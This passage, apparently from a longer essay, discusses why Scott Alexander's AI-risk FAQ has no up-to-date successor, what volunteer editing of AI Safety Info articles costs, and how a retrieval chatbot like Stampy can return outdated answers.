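The LessWrong user Raemon had called the FAQ his "go-to" explanation. When someone asked in 2023 whether it still was, he said yes, for laymen, but added, "I did sure wish there was a more up-to-date one." Ten months later someone asked whether a better one existed yet. In another comment, a critic called the lack of one "a red flag" and wondered whether people struggled to write a good case for AI risk because the case was weak.

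Raemon replied that people had made many similar things, including Stampy, but none had filled quite the same niche. He liked Alexander's prose but felt awkward about copying and changing it, and he thought that writing something new took a lot of skill. He suggested that Alexander do it. The critic found Stampy even shallower than the FAQ. Someone else suggested that people were too busy keeping up with events to rewrite an introduction.

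The lack of a successor is poor evidence that the argument is weak, because a good general introduction is hard to write whether or not its conclusion is true. It is better evidence about incentives, since thousands of people could benefit from a new version but no one person was responsible for producing it. The critic also complained of repeatedly reading the same points from Bostrom's book, and that complaint would be fair if a rewrite only replaced AlphaGo with a newer model.

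Several candidates have appeared since, including MIRI's *The Problem* and AI Safety Info's two introductions. Unlike an editor's note, a new essay can change the argument as well as the facts. But it takes a skilled writer weeks or months, and then it starts to age too. Forum posts were still linking to Alexander's FAQ in May 2026, so a newcomer may arrive at the 2016 version even after a new essay appears.

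A successor can also hide a mistake by leaving it out. Someone who reads only Bengio's 2024 essay can't tell that he once forecast 5 to 20 years.

### Editing by volunteers and searching by machine

AI Safety Info's volunteers can change one article without rewriting the others. If checking an article took half an hour, checking 300 would take 150 hours and cost about $2,100 at the fellowship's rate of a little over $14 an hour. Paying for one round of checks is therefore easier than finding someone who knows all the subjects and is willing to repeat the work the next year.

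Errors survive in the articles nobody reopens. The same claim about what AI can do may appear in dozens of answers, and an editor who corrects the obvious one may miss the rest. Keeping such facts in a single dated article, linked from the others, would make them easier to maintain, but readers would have to open another page. Continuous editing also replaces the old wording, which may make the public page more accurate but makes it harder to find out what the site predicted three years earlier.

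A chatbot that retrieves new documents avoids most of this rewriting, but somebody still has to keep its collection up to date, which didn't happen reliably with Stampy's. Adding new documents doesn't remove old ones, and a search by meaning doesn't account for a passage's age. Someone who asks how AI compares with animals could get an outdated answer based on Alexander's comparison with rats, even if the citation is accurate.

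Developers could make the search favour recent documents. This would help with questions about current models, but for the orthogonality thesis it might rank last week's forum posts above Bostrom's 2012 paper. A better rule would treat facts and arguments differently, but 4.1 shows why that is difficult to automate. The part about contraception is still useful while the part about common sense is out of date, and both could easily end up in the same retrieved passage.
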